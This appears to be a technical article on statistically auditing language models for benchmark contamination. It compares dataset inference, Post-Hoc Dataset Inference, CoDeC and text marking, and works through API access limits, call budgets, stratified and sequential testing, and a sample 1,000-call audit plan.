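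Comparing two halves of the unseen data produced no false positives, but this was an easy test because random halves of one collection have no systematic differences. Each half also had only 500 texts, and the rule for combining p-values pushes clean results towards 1 (ten p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.999).

### False positives on MMLU and DROP

A benchmark auditor rarely has a random half of the benchmark that the model never saw. The obvious substitute is another split of the same benchmark. For example, the test questions can serve as a reference for the training questions. Zarzecki and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The developers had trained the models on GSM8K's training questions but not on those of MMLU or DROP. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks for all three model sizes.

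Six of those nine flags were wrong. The three correct ones are weak evidence that the method works, because it also flagged both benchmarks that the models hadn't seen. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that the method detected those differences.

As with rewordings that are slightly harder than the originals, testing more items makes this problem worse. Suppose a clean model's scores on the suspect and reference texts differ by 0.1 standard deviations because of style alone. With n texts in each set, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. The normal approximation gives these false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.1:

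| Texts in each set | Difference in standard errors | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 28% |
| 500 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 83% |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 97% |

A mismatch of this size is hard to notice in advance. A classifier that used only this score would have an AUC of 0.53. If the auditor checked the match with 100 texts per set, the AUC would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to distinguish 0.53 from the 0.50 expected by chance.

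Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, produced a false positive from an even smaller mismatch. They randomly divided one author's blog posts into three groups and fine-tuned a model on one group. Dataset inference then compared the other two groups, which the model had not seen, and gave a p-value of 0.002. A text classifier could barely tell those two groups apart, with an AUC of 0.52.

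A likely cause of this is that Zhao and colleagues took at least five passages from each post and the t-test treated every passage as independent. With ten or more passages per post, the p-value fell below 0.001. They attribute the result to differences in topic between posts, but they had shuffled the posts first, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. Grouping may also have contributed to the false positives on DROP, where many questions share a passage.

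Comparing several models on the same texts gives some protection. Zarzecki and colleagues also ran the method on Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, whose training data isn't fully public. Gemma 3 was the only family the method didn't flag on GSM8K's training questions. If the mismatch between the splits were enough to trigger a flag for any model, it should have triggered one for Gemma 3. This makes the flags for the other two families somewhat more credible, although models may differ in how strongly style affects them.

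### Generating the reference set

Zhao and colleagues proposed Post-Hoc Dataset Inference for cases where no matching unseen texts exist. A language model writes the reference set:

1. Cut the suspect documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and divide them into two pools.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the first pool so that it learns to imitate the documents. Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3 8B.
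3. Cut each snippet in the second pool in half and have the fine-tuned model write a new ending. The real endings are the suspect set, and the generated endings are the reference set.
4. Train one classifier to tell real endings from generated ones using only the text. Train a second classifier that also receives the audited model's scores, such as its loss.
5. On new pairs of endings, test whether the second classifier separates real from generated better than the first.

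The method uses two classifiers because generated text is never a perfect imitation. If the audited model's scores help only because the generated endings read differently, the text classifier should already have detected that difference. Any further improvement from the scores should come from the audited model having seen the real endings.

This works only if the generated texts are hard to distinguish from the real ones. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the texts, a classifier could tell real from generated with an AUC of 0.99. With their fine-tuned generator, the AUC was 0.52.

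They tested Pythia-1B on 16 parts of the Pile, each with seen and unseen texts, and got all 32 verdicts right at a p-value threshold of 0.05. Four of the p-values for unseen texts were close to that threshold, between 0.06 and 0.09 in the paper's table, although the paper says they were all above 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of texts in the final test, counting real and generated endings together. Most datasets gave p-values below 0.05 with fewer than 1,000 texts. They report that all datasets gave p-values below 0.01 with 2,000 texts, but their main results, also from 2,000 texts, include 0.04 for Wikipedia and 0.02 for a set of grant abstracts.

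This analysis reduced only the amount of text in the final test, while the generator still learned from the full first pool. For Hacker News, a technology forum, that pool came from 3,000 documents with up to 10 snippets each. For Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, it came from 290 documents with up to 200 snippets each. An auditor with a small benchmark has less text for both the generator and the test.

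### Post-hoc inference with 2,000 texts and with nearly all the data

Zarzecki and colleagues took 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, from each of four parts of the Pile and ran the method on four sizes of Pythia. They then repeated the final stage with generated texts that Zhao and colleagues had released, which came from generators trained on nearly the full data. Each setting had 16 cases with seen texts and 16 with unseen texts.

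| | 2,000 texts | Nearly full data |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the text classifier | 0.79 to 0.90 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Seen texts flagged | 0 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Unseen texts wrongly flagged | 4 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Correct verdicts | 12 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

An auditor who never flagged anything would have got 16 of 32 right, so the method did worse than that with 2,000 texts.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that the method is underpowered at benchmark scale, but that describes only part of the failure. If low power were the only problem, p-values for seen texts would still tend to be low, though often not low enough to fall below their threshold of 0.1, and the test would wrongly flag about 10% of unseen texts.

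The results with 2,000 texts were different. On Europarl, the p-values were about 1.000 for both seen and unseen texts at every model size. A one-sided p-value that close to 1 means the difference was clearly in the wrong direction, so adding the audited model's scores made the classifier worse. On unseen Hacker News texts, the p-values were between 0.006 and 0.049, and the method wrongly flagged all four models. These four errors share the same texts, so they are closer to one failure than to four. If the auditor had kept the same generators and tested more pairs of endings, both results would probably have become more extreme.

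The small sample caused bias as well as variance. The generator had little text to learn from, so it wrote poor imitations, which can distort the result in either direction.

If the text alone reveals nearly every generated ending, the audited model's scores add little information, which can hide contamination even if the model saw the real endings. Zhao and colleagues found this with the GPT-4 paraphrases, which gave p-values of 1.0 for both seen and unseen texts.

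A small dataset can also make an uncontaminated model look contaminated. A model's loss depends on how predictable a text is, so the loss can help identify generated endings even if the model has seen neither the original nor the generated version. The text classifier is supposed to account for this, but it learns from a limited number of examples and will miss some of the differences. On Hacker News, adding the audited model's scores raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.93 for unseen texts, but only to about 0.91 for seen ones.

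This problem is easy to detect, unlike the slight mismatch between two splits of a benchmark. An AUC of 0.88 is clearly distinguishable from 0.5 even with 100 texts per set, so the auditor can check the text classifier first and disregard the p-value if the generated texts are too easy to spot.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, because the length of the endings also changed. With 2,000 texts, the generator wrote endings of 128 tokens, while the endings that Zhao and colleagues released are about 16 to 32 tokens, half of a 32- or 64-token snippet. They had kept the snippets short because generators imitate short passages better. Longer endings also give the classifier more text to classify, so the AUC would probably have risen even with the same training data. An experiment that varied only the number of documents would show how much of the bias came from the small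 sample.

Even with the full data, the method missed nine of the 16 cases with seen texts. It missed all four Stack Exchange cases, but their p-values fell from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.12 for the largest, which looks like a lack of statistical power. The p-values for web pages from Common Crawl stayed between 0.58 and 0.83.

Zhao and colleagues had detected both datasets on the same four models, with p-values of 0.02 or less. The outlier settings may explain the difference. Zarzecki and colleagues used the same outlier rule for every model, whereas Zhao and colleagues tuned theirs, removing 1% of values for the largest Pythia model and 20% for the smallest. An auditor of a closed model would have no known cases to tune the rule on.

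LLM Dataset Inference did much better on the same 2,000 documents per dataset because it had real unseen texts from the same source. It got 28 of 32 verdicts right, and the four errors were all misses on Common Crawl, with p-values of 0.95 or more.

### CoDeC and the effect of an example from the same dataset

An auditor can also do without a reference set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compare the model's confidence in a text with and without another text from the same dataset in front of it. An example usually helps if the dataset is new to the model, because it shows the format, style and vocabulary. A model trained on the dataset already knows these, and the example may disrupt what it has memorized. Their method, CoDeC, works as follows:

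1. Compute the average log-probability of the text's tokens on its own.
2. Put a randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front and compute the average again, leaving out the first ten tokens of the text in both cases.
3. Count the item if the example lowered the model's confidence.

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items counted. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, those below 60% as no evidence, and those in between as ambiguous. On models with known training data, the score separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999.

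It also needs few items. Zawalski and colleagues tested one model, Pythia-1.4B, with ten datasets and found stable scores with 100 items. With 1,000 items, the variation from the choice of examples fell below 1%. By the usual formula for a proportion, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 items and 1.3 with 1,000.

Very small benchmarks are still a problem. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 84% on AIME 2024, which is above the contamination threshold. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 93%, and the result could easily belong in the ambiguous range.

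A stable contamination score may not be specific to the items tested. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its score also rose sharply on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. They acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data, because training on closely related data has the same effect.

In Zarzecki and colleagues' results on the Pile, CoDeC's scores for Common Crawl were 86% to 88% on seen texts and 84% to 86% on unseen ones. For Europarl, the unseen texts scored slightly higher than the seen ones. The sample was large enough, since the standard error with 2,000 documents is below one point, but CoDeC flagged all 32 cases and was right about 16 of them.

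It did no better on GSM8K with OLMo 2. The 7-billion-parameter model had a score of 56% on the training questions it had seen and above 80% on the test questions it hadn't.

Zawalski and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a CoDeC score of 100% on GSM8K's training questions and 27% on its test questions. Its developers had deliberately trained it on the training questions and removed material that overlapped heavily with the test questions. CoDeC can therefore separate two splits in some cases, but an auditor can't count on it.

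The auditor's choice of items can also shift the score. Zawalski and colleagues mixed four unrelated datasets that each scored below 20%, and the mixtures scored 37% to 57%, because an example from another source doesn't help the model. An auditor who tests a single MMLU subject should therefore expect a lower score than from all 57 together, whether or not the model is contaminated. A random sample from the whole benchmark avoids this because it keeps the same mix of subjects.

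### 201 correct verdicts out of 335

Across all their tests with known answers, Zarzecki and colleagues got 201 correct verdicts out of 335. The study covered 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, including medical models and PLLuM, a family of Polish models. They counted an inconclusive CoDeC score as incorrect.

The overall rate of 60% is worse than it sounds, because most of the cases were clean. The last column below shows the number of clean cases, calculated from the paper's totals. An auditor who never flagged anything would have got that many verdicts right.

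| Method | Correct verdicts | Correct if never flagging |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 96 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 28 |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 96 |
| All | 201 of 335 | 220 |

Only LLM Dataset Inference beat that baseline. It detected 23 of 48 contaminated cases and wrongly flagged 14 of 96 clean ones. Six of the false positives were those on MMLU and DROP, and the other eight came from a dataset used to align the PLLuM models with human preferences. On that dataset, the p-value was 0.00 for all 11 PLLuM models, although the totals imply that only three had trained on it.

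The misses are harder to explain. The PLLuM developers also fine-tuned six of the models on two instruction datasets. The unseen splits were small, so Zarzecki and colleagues had only about 1,600 examples for one dataset and 1,150 for the other. LLM Dataset Inference missed 11 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, which Zarzecki and colleagues attribute partly to the small splits.

Sample size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. After setting aside 250 examples for the regression, the auditor would still have roughly 900 to 1,350 for the test, and Maini and colleagues needed no more than 1,000 for any part of the Pile. If low power were the only problem, most of the p-values should still have been below 0.5, but eight of the 12 were above it. That pattern could be chance, since there were only two datasets and six related models, but there is no sign that more examples would have helped. The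 scores may not pick up this kind of fine-tuning, or a mismatch between the splits may have hidden it.

### Marking text before release

A publisher can strengthen the signal from each text instead of collecting more texts. In *LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025), the publisher replaces some of the least predictable words in each sentence with even less predictable synonyms. The meaning stays roughly the same, but a model that trains on the text tends to memorize the unusual words.

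German and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-1 7B on book excerpts and ran a t-test on a variant of Min-K%. They drew groups of seen and unseen excerpts 100 times for each group size and averaged the p-values. The average fell below 0.05 at six excerpts per group with marked text and at 40 with unmarked text.

This means that marking made the difference between seen and unseen texts about 2.6 times as large relative to its spread, because the required sample size varies with the inverse square of that ratio. When only 35% of the suspect excerpts had been in the training data, the test needed 50 excerpts per group, very close to the 49 expected from dilution alone if six are enough without it (6/0.35²).

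Some auditors would need more than six excerpts, because many individual samples will have p-values above 0.05 even when the average is 0.05. A one-sided test would reach significance about 75% of the time by the normal approximation, which is rough for groups this small. The auditor would probably need many more excerpts if the model had been trained on the text only once, in pretraining.

The mark survives some further training. After German and colleagues fine-tuned another model, LLaMA-3 8B, on a set of company emails, the AUC for single excerpts fell only from 0.97 to 0.91. But a developer who knows the method can remove the mark by replacing the least predictable words with common synonyms. This brought detection back to the level of unmarked text. The auditor still needs unseen texts that match the suspect ones, and it is too late to mark the copies of GSM8K or MMLU already in circulation.

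## Choosing a statistic under limited access and a fixed budget

A benchmark's publisher decides whether to mark it, and most of the other statistics covered so far need permissions that the provider of a closed model can withhold. The auditor should first check what the model's interface allows, then what the benchmark allows, and finally how many calls the budget covers.

### What providers allow in late 2026

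OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, lists log-probabilities only for text that the model generates. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), an open specification for similar interfaces, also provides them only for sampled tokens. An auditor can't submit a benchmark file or a correct answer through such an interface and get back the probability the model assigns to it. This rules out the order test, dataset inference, CoDeC and the Zero-CoT Probe's all-token probability, unless the model has open weights and the auditor can run it.

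Even for generated text, developers can use the log-probability options only if they set the reasoning effort to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* as of late November 2026. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. An October version of the guide also lists the setting for GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's models have a similar split. According to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can disable reasoning on Claude Opus 5 at effort levels up to "high", but not on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1. The page mentions no log-probability option, so an auditor of these models should plan for text-only access.

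In both product lines, a newer version lost a setting that its predecessor had, and the older version may not stay available. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, and requests to the model now return an error, though researchers can apply for continued access. An auditor who needs answers without reasoning should collect them while a suitable version is still running.

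Always-on reasoning is a serious problem for the Zero-CoT Probe, because a model told to return only the answer may still reason before replying. Lan and colleagues checked that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 used no reasoning tokens in these replies, but they warn that the answer-only instruction may become less effective as models are optimized for reasoning. If reasoning can't be turned off, the auditor can choose the lowest effort setting and record how many reasoning tokens each answer used. Discarding the answers that used reasoning tokens could bias the sample, because a model may skip reasoning more often on questions it remembers.

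On open-weight models, the probe avoids this by writing the start of the reply itself. Anthropic once offered the same control and recommended it in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from Agno, which makes software for AI agents. A user's forum post from June 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, quotes the resulting error message, which says that the conversation must end with a user message. OpenAI's interface accepts earlier assistant messages as input, but OpenAI describes them as previous turns, not as the start of the next reply.

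| What the auditor can do | Statistics this allows | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's text | CleanScore with generated answers; scores on old and new benchmarks | Any model |
| Also switch off reasoning | Zero-CoT accuracy and consistency | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Opus 5 |
| Also see log-probabilities of generated tokens | PaCoST; usually first-token probability | The OpenAI models in the row above |
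| Get log-probabilities of supplied text | All-token probability; order test; dataset inference; CoDeC | Open-weight models |

First-token probability is usually, but not always, available because the interface returns probabilities for only the chosen token and a limited number of alternatives. If the correct token isn't among them, the auditor knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. When that upper bound is small, scoring the missing probability as zero in both versions of the question introduces little error.

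The answer format can also block access to log-probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that these models returned log-probabilities with reasoning off, but returned an empty list when the developer also enforced a fixed output structure. An auditor should try a few throwaway questions with the exact settings planned for the audit.

Rate limits mostly affect how long an audit takes, but refusals can also affect its result. Anthropic counts refused requests against the rate limit, and Claude Opus 5.5 has safety classifiers for biology and cybersecurity that a science benchmark could trigger. The auditor should therefore count refusals separately for the original and matched questions. If the model refuses one version more often, scoring refusals as wrong answers will create an accuracy gap between them.

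### Hidden answers, few released items and private questions

If the publisher keeps the answers secret, consistency is the only one of the probe's metrics that can be used without extra work. It needed about 1,000 items on Omni-MATH but probably needs fewer on easier benchmarks, where the model's reasoned answer is usually right and can serve as the answer key. On 700 MATH training questions, Lan and colleagues got a Contamination Confidence of 0.891 with consistency and 0.879 with accuracy for OLMo 2, and 0.977 and 0.992 respectively for OLMo 3.

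An auditor could also make an answer key. Solving 200 school-level problems by hand or with a stronger model is likely to be cheaper than measuring consistency on 1,000. Errors in the key would make the gap harder to detect, so two independent solutions per problem are worth the cost.

If a benchmark's publisher releases only 50 sample questions, an auditor can test no more than 50, whatever the budget. Those 50 are also the most likely to have leaked because they are public, so a positive result on them is weak evidence that the hidden questions leaked too.

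Reference questions and control items are useful only while they stay private, but the audit itself sends them to the company under audit. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 require 30-day data retention unless Anthropic expressly authorizes zero retention. Retention doesn't mean that a company trains on the questions, but the auditor can no longer be sure they are private. If they enter a later model's training data, that model's score on the reference set will rise, which shrinks the gap between its benchmark and reference scores and hides contamination.

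Opoku and Banahene kept their rewordings and control questions private until they had finished scoring, then published them with a warning to treat them as used. Auditors can take three more precautions:

- Test the prompts on questions they don't mind losing.
- Send only the questions. A text-only audit never has to reveal the answer key, whereas scoring the probability of a correct answer means submitting it.
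- Generate new reference questions for each audit. This is cheap for the Zero-CoT Probe, which only needs new numbers and wording, but expensive for questions written by people.

### Calls per statistic

The table counts calls at the sample sizes that the researchers used or recommended. A short call returns only an answer.

| Statistic | Items | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-CoT probability metrics | 100 | 200 short |
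| Zero-CoT accuracy | 200 to 500 | 400 to 1,000 short |
| Zero-CoT consistency | 1,000 | 4,000, half with full reasoning |
| CleanScore on GSM8K | 200 audited, 60 control | 780 with reasoning |
| PaCoST | 400 | 1,600 |
| GSM8K against GSM1K | 1,319 old, 1,205 new | 2,524 with reasoning |
| CoDeC | 100 | 200 scored texts |
| Order test, 250 shuffles | Whole benchmark | 251 passes over the benchmark |

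Of the probe's metrics, consistency has the loosest access requirement but takes the most calls. It needs four per item, because the auditor must collect an answer with reasoning and one without for both versions of each question. PaCoST also takes four calls per item, two for the answers and two for the model's confidence in them.

The order test uses the most tokens. MNLI's 1,000 items contain 235,000 tokens, so 251 passes process about 59 million. Since the gains level off at about 25 shuffles, 26 passes, or about 6 million tokens, would do nearly as well. ConStat can require even more calls if the auditor has to run the reference models. Running 21 models on 2,000 items from each of two benchmarks produces 84,000 answers.

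Calls that ask for reasoning cost much more than calls that ask only for an answer. On MATH-500, Lan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's replies averaged 1,982 characters with reasoning and about 18 without. Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic. If a question has 200 tokens, a bare answer has 10, and a reasoned answer has 1,000, a short call costs about 0.13 cents and a reasoned call costs 2.6 cents. At those rates, the accuracy audit with 500 items would cost $1.25, the 780 CleanScore calls about $20, and the consistency audit about $55.

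These sums are small next to the cost of writing questions by hand. GSM1K's questions cost about $150 each, while ConStat used a language model to write its questions for less than 8 cents each. Open-weight models can be almost free to query. Opoku and Banahene ran their models in free sessions on Kaggle, an online data-science platform.

### New items or repeated answers

Asking each question several times reduces the effect of randomness in the answers, but the auditor could use those calls for new questions instead. The auditor can't switch the randomness off on many current models. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting, which controls randomness, whenever reasoning is on, and Anthropic dropped the setting from version 1.0 of its Python library.

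Suppose the auditor tests n items and collects K pairs of answers for each, where a pair is one answer to the original and one to its matched version. Let B be the variance of the true gap between items and W the variance from randomness in a single pair of answers. Then

variance of the average gap = (B + W/K) / n.

If preparing an item costs c and a pair of answers costs a, the total cost is n(c + Ka). For a fixed budget, n is therefore proportional to 1/(c + Ka), and the variance is proportional to

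(B + W/K)(c + Ka) = Bc + Wa + KBa + Wc/K.

Only the last two terms depend on K. Setting the derivative, Ba − Wc/K², to zero gives

best K = √(cW / (aB)).

For example, take B = 0.10 and W = 0.20, which add up to roughly the variance of the 8-point gap used as an example at the start. Each new item costs 50 cents to write and check, and each pair of reasoned answers costs 5 cents. The best K is then √20, or about 4.5. With a budget of $200, the choices compare as follows:

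| Pairs of answers per item | Items | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 285 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 133 | 2.9 |

The exact value hardly matters, since anything from three to seven pairs gives a standard error of about 2.3 points.

If the matched questions already exist and only calls are limited, a new item costs nothing and the formula gives K = 0, so the auditor should ask each question once and use as many questions as possible. With 1,000 calls, asking 500 items once gives a standard error of 2.4 points, while asking 125 items four times gives 3.5. Repeats become worthwhile again when the auditor has used every available item, as with a 30-problem competition.

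The auditor has to estimate B and W from a pilot. If the pilot collects four pairs of answers for each of 50 items, W is the variance of an item's four differences, averaged over the 50 items. B is the variance of the 50 items' mean differences, minus W/4.

### Audited items or control items

An auditor who uses a control bank has to divide the budget between two gaps, each with its own uncertainty. If the audited and control items have variances V₁ and V₂, and there are n₁ and n₂ of them, the variance of the difference is V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂. With costs of c₁ and c₂ per item, the best ratio is

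n₂/n₁ = √(V₂c₁ / (V₁c₂)).

If the variances and costs are equal, the auditor should use as many control items as audited ones. If a control item costs four times as much as an audited one because someone has to write it from scratch, the auditor should use half as many control items as audited ones.

CleanScore used 200 audited and 60 control items on GSM8K. Splitting the same 260 items evenly would have made the standard error of the difference 16% smaller. But CleanScore's guardrail requires a much wider interval for fewer than 200 audited items, so moving items to the control bank would have widened the interval overall. Under that rule, it is better to keep the 200 audited items and add 140 controls, which raises the number of calls from 780 to 1,200 and cuts the standard error by about a third.

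Opoku and Banahene recommend a control bank at least as large as the audited sample. Their planned larger audit meets that recommendation and would require 5,100 questions per model.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the benchmark into groups, such as subjects or difficulty levels, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its share of the benchmark. If group h makes up a share w of the benchmark and its items have standard deviation s, then

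variance of the estimate = sum over the groups of w²s²/n,

where n is the number of items drawn from that group. For a fixed total with equal costs, the best n is proportional to ws, so more variable groups get more items.

How much stratified sampling helps depends on the statistic. Suppose an audit makes an unpaired comparison of scores, half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A simple random sample has a variance of 0.24 per item. Sampling each half in proportion to its size reduces this by more than a third, to 0.15.

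Stratifying by difficulty reduces the variance of a paired gap much less, because pairing has already removed most of the effect of difficulty. Suppose the gap is 2 points with 10% discordant pairs in the easy half, and 14 points with 50% in the hard half. Proportional sampling reduces the variance by only 1%, while the best allocation of 200 items, 63 easy and 137 hard, reduces it by 13%.

Stratification still protects against a sample that misses a small subject entirely, which matters if only that subject leaked. The auditor has to define the groups and allocation before the main audit. Opoku and Banahene allow an allocation based on observed variance only if the variance comes from pilot data.

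For their MATH tests, Lan and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of seven problem types. A plain average of those results estimates the result for the whole benchmark only if all seven types are equally common in it. Otherwise, auditors need to weight each type by its share of the benchmark, which is easy to forget.

### Adding items until the result is significant

If an auditor gets a p-value of 0.08 with 100 items, tests 50 more, and keeps adding items until p falls below 0.05, the false-positive rate rises well above 5%, because each check is another chance to flag a clean model by mistake.

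Testing repeatedly as data accumulate raises the false-positive rate. Suppose the model is clean and the auditor recalculates the one-sided exact McNemar p-value after every discordant pair, up to 20 pairs. The p-value will fall below 0.05 at some point in 9.9% of audits, whereas a single test after all 20 pairs would flag the model in only 2.1%, since the exact test is conservative. In larger audits, ten evenly spaced checks with a two-sided 5% test give a false-positive rate of about 19%. If the auditor keeps checking without limit, a false positive is eventually certain.

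The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size in advance and test once. Opoku and Banahene registered their sample sizes, guardrail and claim rule before putting any questions to the audited models. They also restricted extra training runs in their contamination experiments so that nobody could repeat an experiment until it gave a convenient result. Before adding more runs later, they committed to reporting all of them.

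The other remedy is a sequential test, which remains valid whenever the auditor stops. For right-or-wrong marks, it can work like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For each discordant pair that favors the original, multiply the score by 1.4. For each one that favors the matched version, multiply it by 0.6.
3. Flag the model if the score ever reaches 20.

For a clean model, both outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1 and the expected score stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%. The multipliers 1.4 and 0.6 are twice 0.7 and 0.3, and they work best if a contaminated model favors the original in 70% of discordant pairs. The auditor can choose a value other than 70%, but has to do so before the audit.

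This flexibility reduces power at any given sample size. In the Zero-CoT Probe's test on 100 contaminated problems, the discordant pairs split 16 to 6, which gave a p-value of 0.026. The sequential score would be 1.4¹⁶ × 0.6⁶, or about 10, which is below the threshold of 20, so the auditor would have to continue. If the gap stayed at 10 points and 22% of pairs were discordant, the score would reach 20 after about 130 items on average. A fixed-size audit needs about the same number for 80% power. Some sequential audits would stop much sooner and others much later.

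A sequential audit of a clean model would usually never stop on its own, so the auditor needs to set a maximum number of items. Stopping at that maximum reduces power but can't raise the false-positive rate. A long sequential test, like a large fixed sample, can still flag a clean model if the matched questions are slightly too hard.

### An audit with 1,000 calls

Suppose an auditor has text-only access to a model, a public benchmark of 1,000 math problems with known answers, and a budget of 1,000 calls. The matched questions are easy to generate, and the auditor can turn off the model's reasoning.

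Zero-CoT accuracy is the best choice here. Consistency would use four calls per item, covering only 250 items, and is unnecessary because the auditor has the answer key. CleanScore would use three calls per item, covering 333 items including controls, and would miss any gain that carries over to reworded questions. Because only calls are limited, the auditor should ask each question once.

The remaining decision is whether to use some of the calls on control items. Using nearly all of them on the benchmark would cover 480 items. If 20% of pairs are discordant, which seems plausible from the earlier audits, this sample would give 80% power to detect a gap of about 5 points. But a gap could also arise because the new numbers made the problems harder. Splitting the 480 pairs equally between audited and control items would account for this, but would raise the detectable gap to about 10 points.

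A plan in stages avoids paying for controls that turn out to be unnecessary:

1. **Pilot, 40 calls.** Ask both versions of 20 problems that won't be in the main sample. Check that the replies contain only an answer and that the interface reports no reasoning tokens.
2. **Main test, 600 calls.** Draw 300 problems at random within each subject, in proportion to its size. Ask both versions once, in random order, so that a change in the service affects both equally. Run one McNemar test at the 5% level.
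3. **Controls, 360 calls, only if the main test flags the model.** Write 180 new problems in the style of the benchmark, make a matched version of each with the same method, and test whether the benchmark gap exceeds the control gap.

The main test has 80% power to detect a gap of about 6.4 points. It would detect the 10-point gap from the Omni-MATH experiment about 98% of the time. If only half the benchmark leaked, a 6.4-point average gap would require a gap of nearly 13 points on the leaked half.

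Running the third stage only after a positive main test doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because that stage can only withdraw a flag. It also keeps the 360 control questions private if the model passes. The benchmark gap has to exceed the control gap by about 7 points for the difference to be significant. If the difference isn't significant, the auditor can report that the model does better on the published questions, but not that contamination is the reason.

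If the main test doesn't flag the model, the auditor should report the interval and leave the remaining 360 calls unused, or use them for a different question. Using them to add benchmark items and test again would raise the chance of a false positive, unless the plan had included the second test and set a stricter threshold for both.

The plan fails if the model can't turn off reasoning. The auditor could then use CleanScore with 200 audited items and 133 controls, which takes 999 calls. In Opoku and Banahene's simulations, even with 200 controls, their claim rule detected a 10-point advantage on GSM8K only 13% of the time. Detection would be even less likely for a strong model with few discordant pairs. The auditor could still report how large the published wording's advantage might be, but 1,000 calls would probably be too few to tell whether the model had seen the benchmark.
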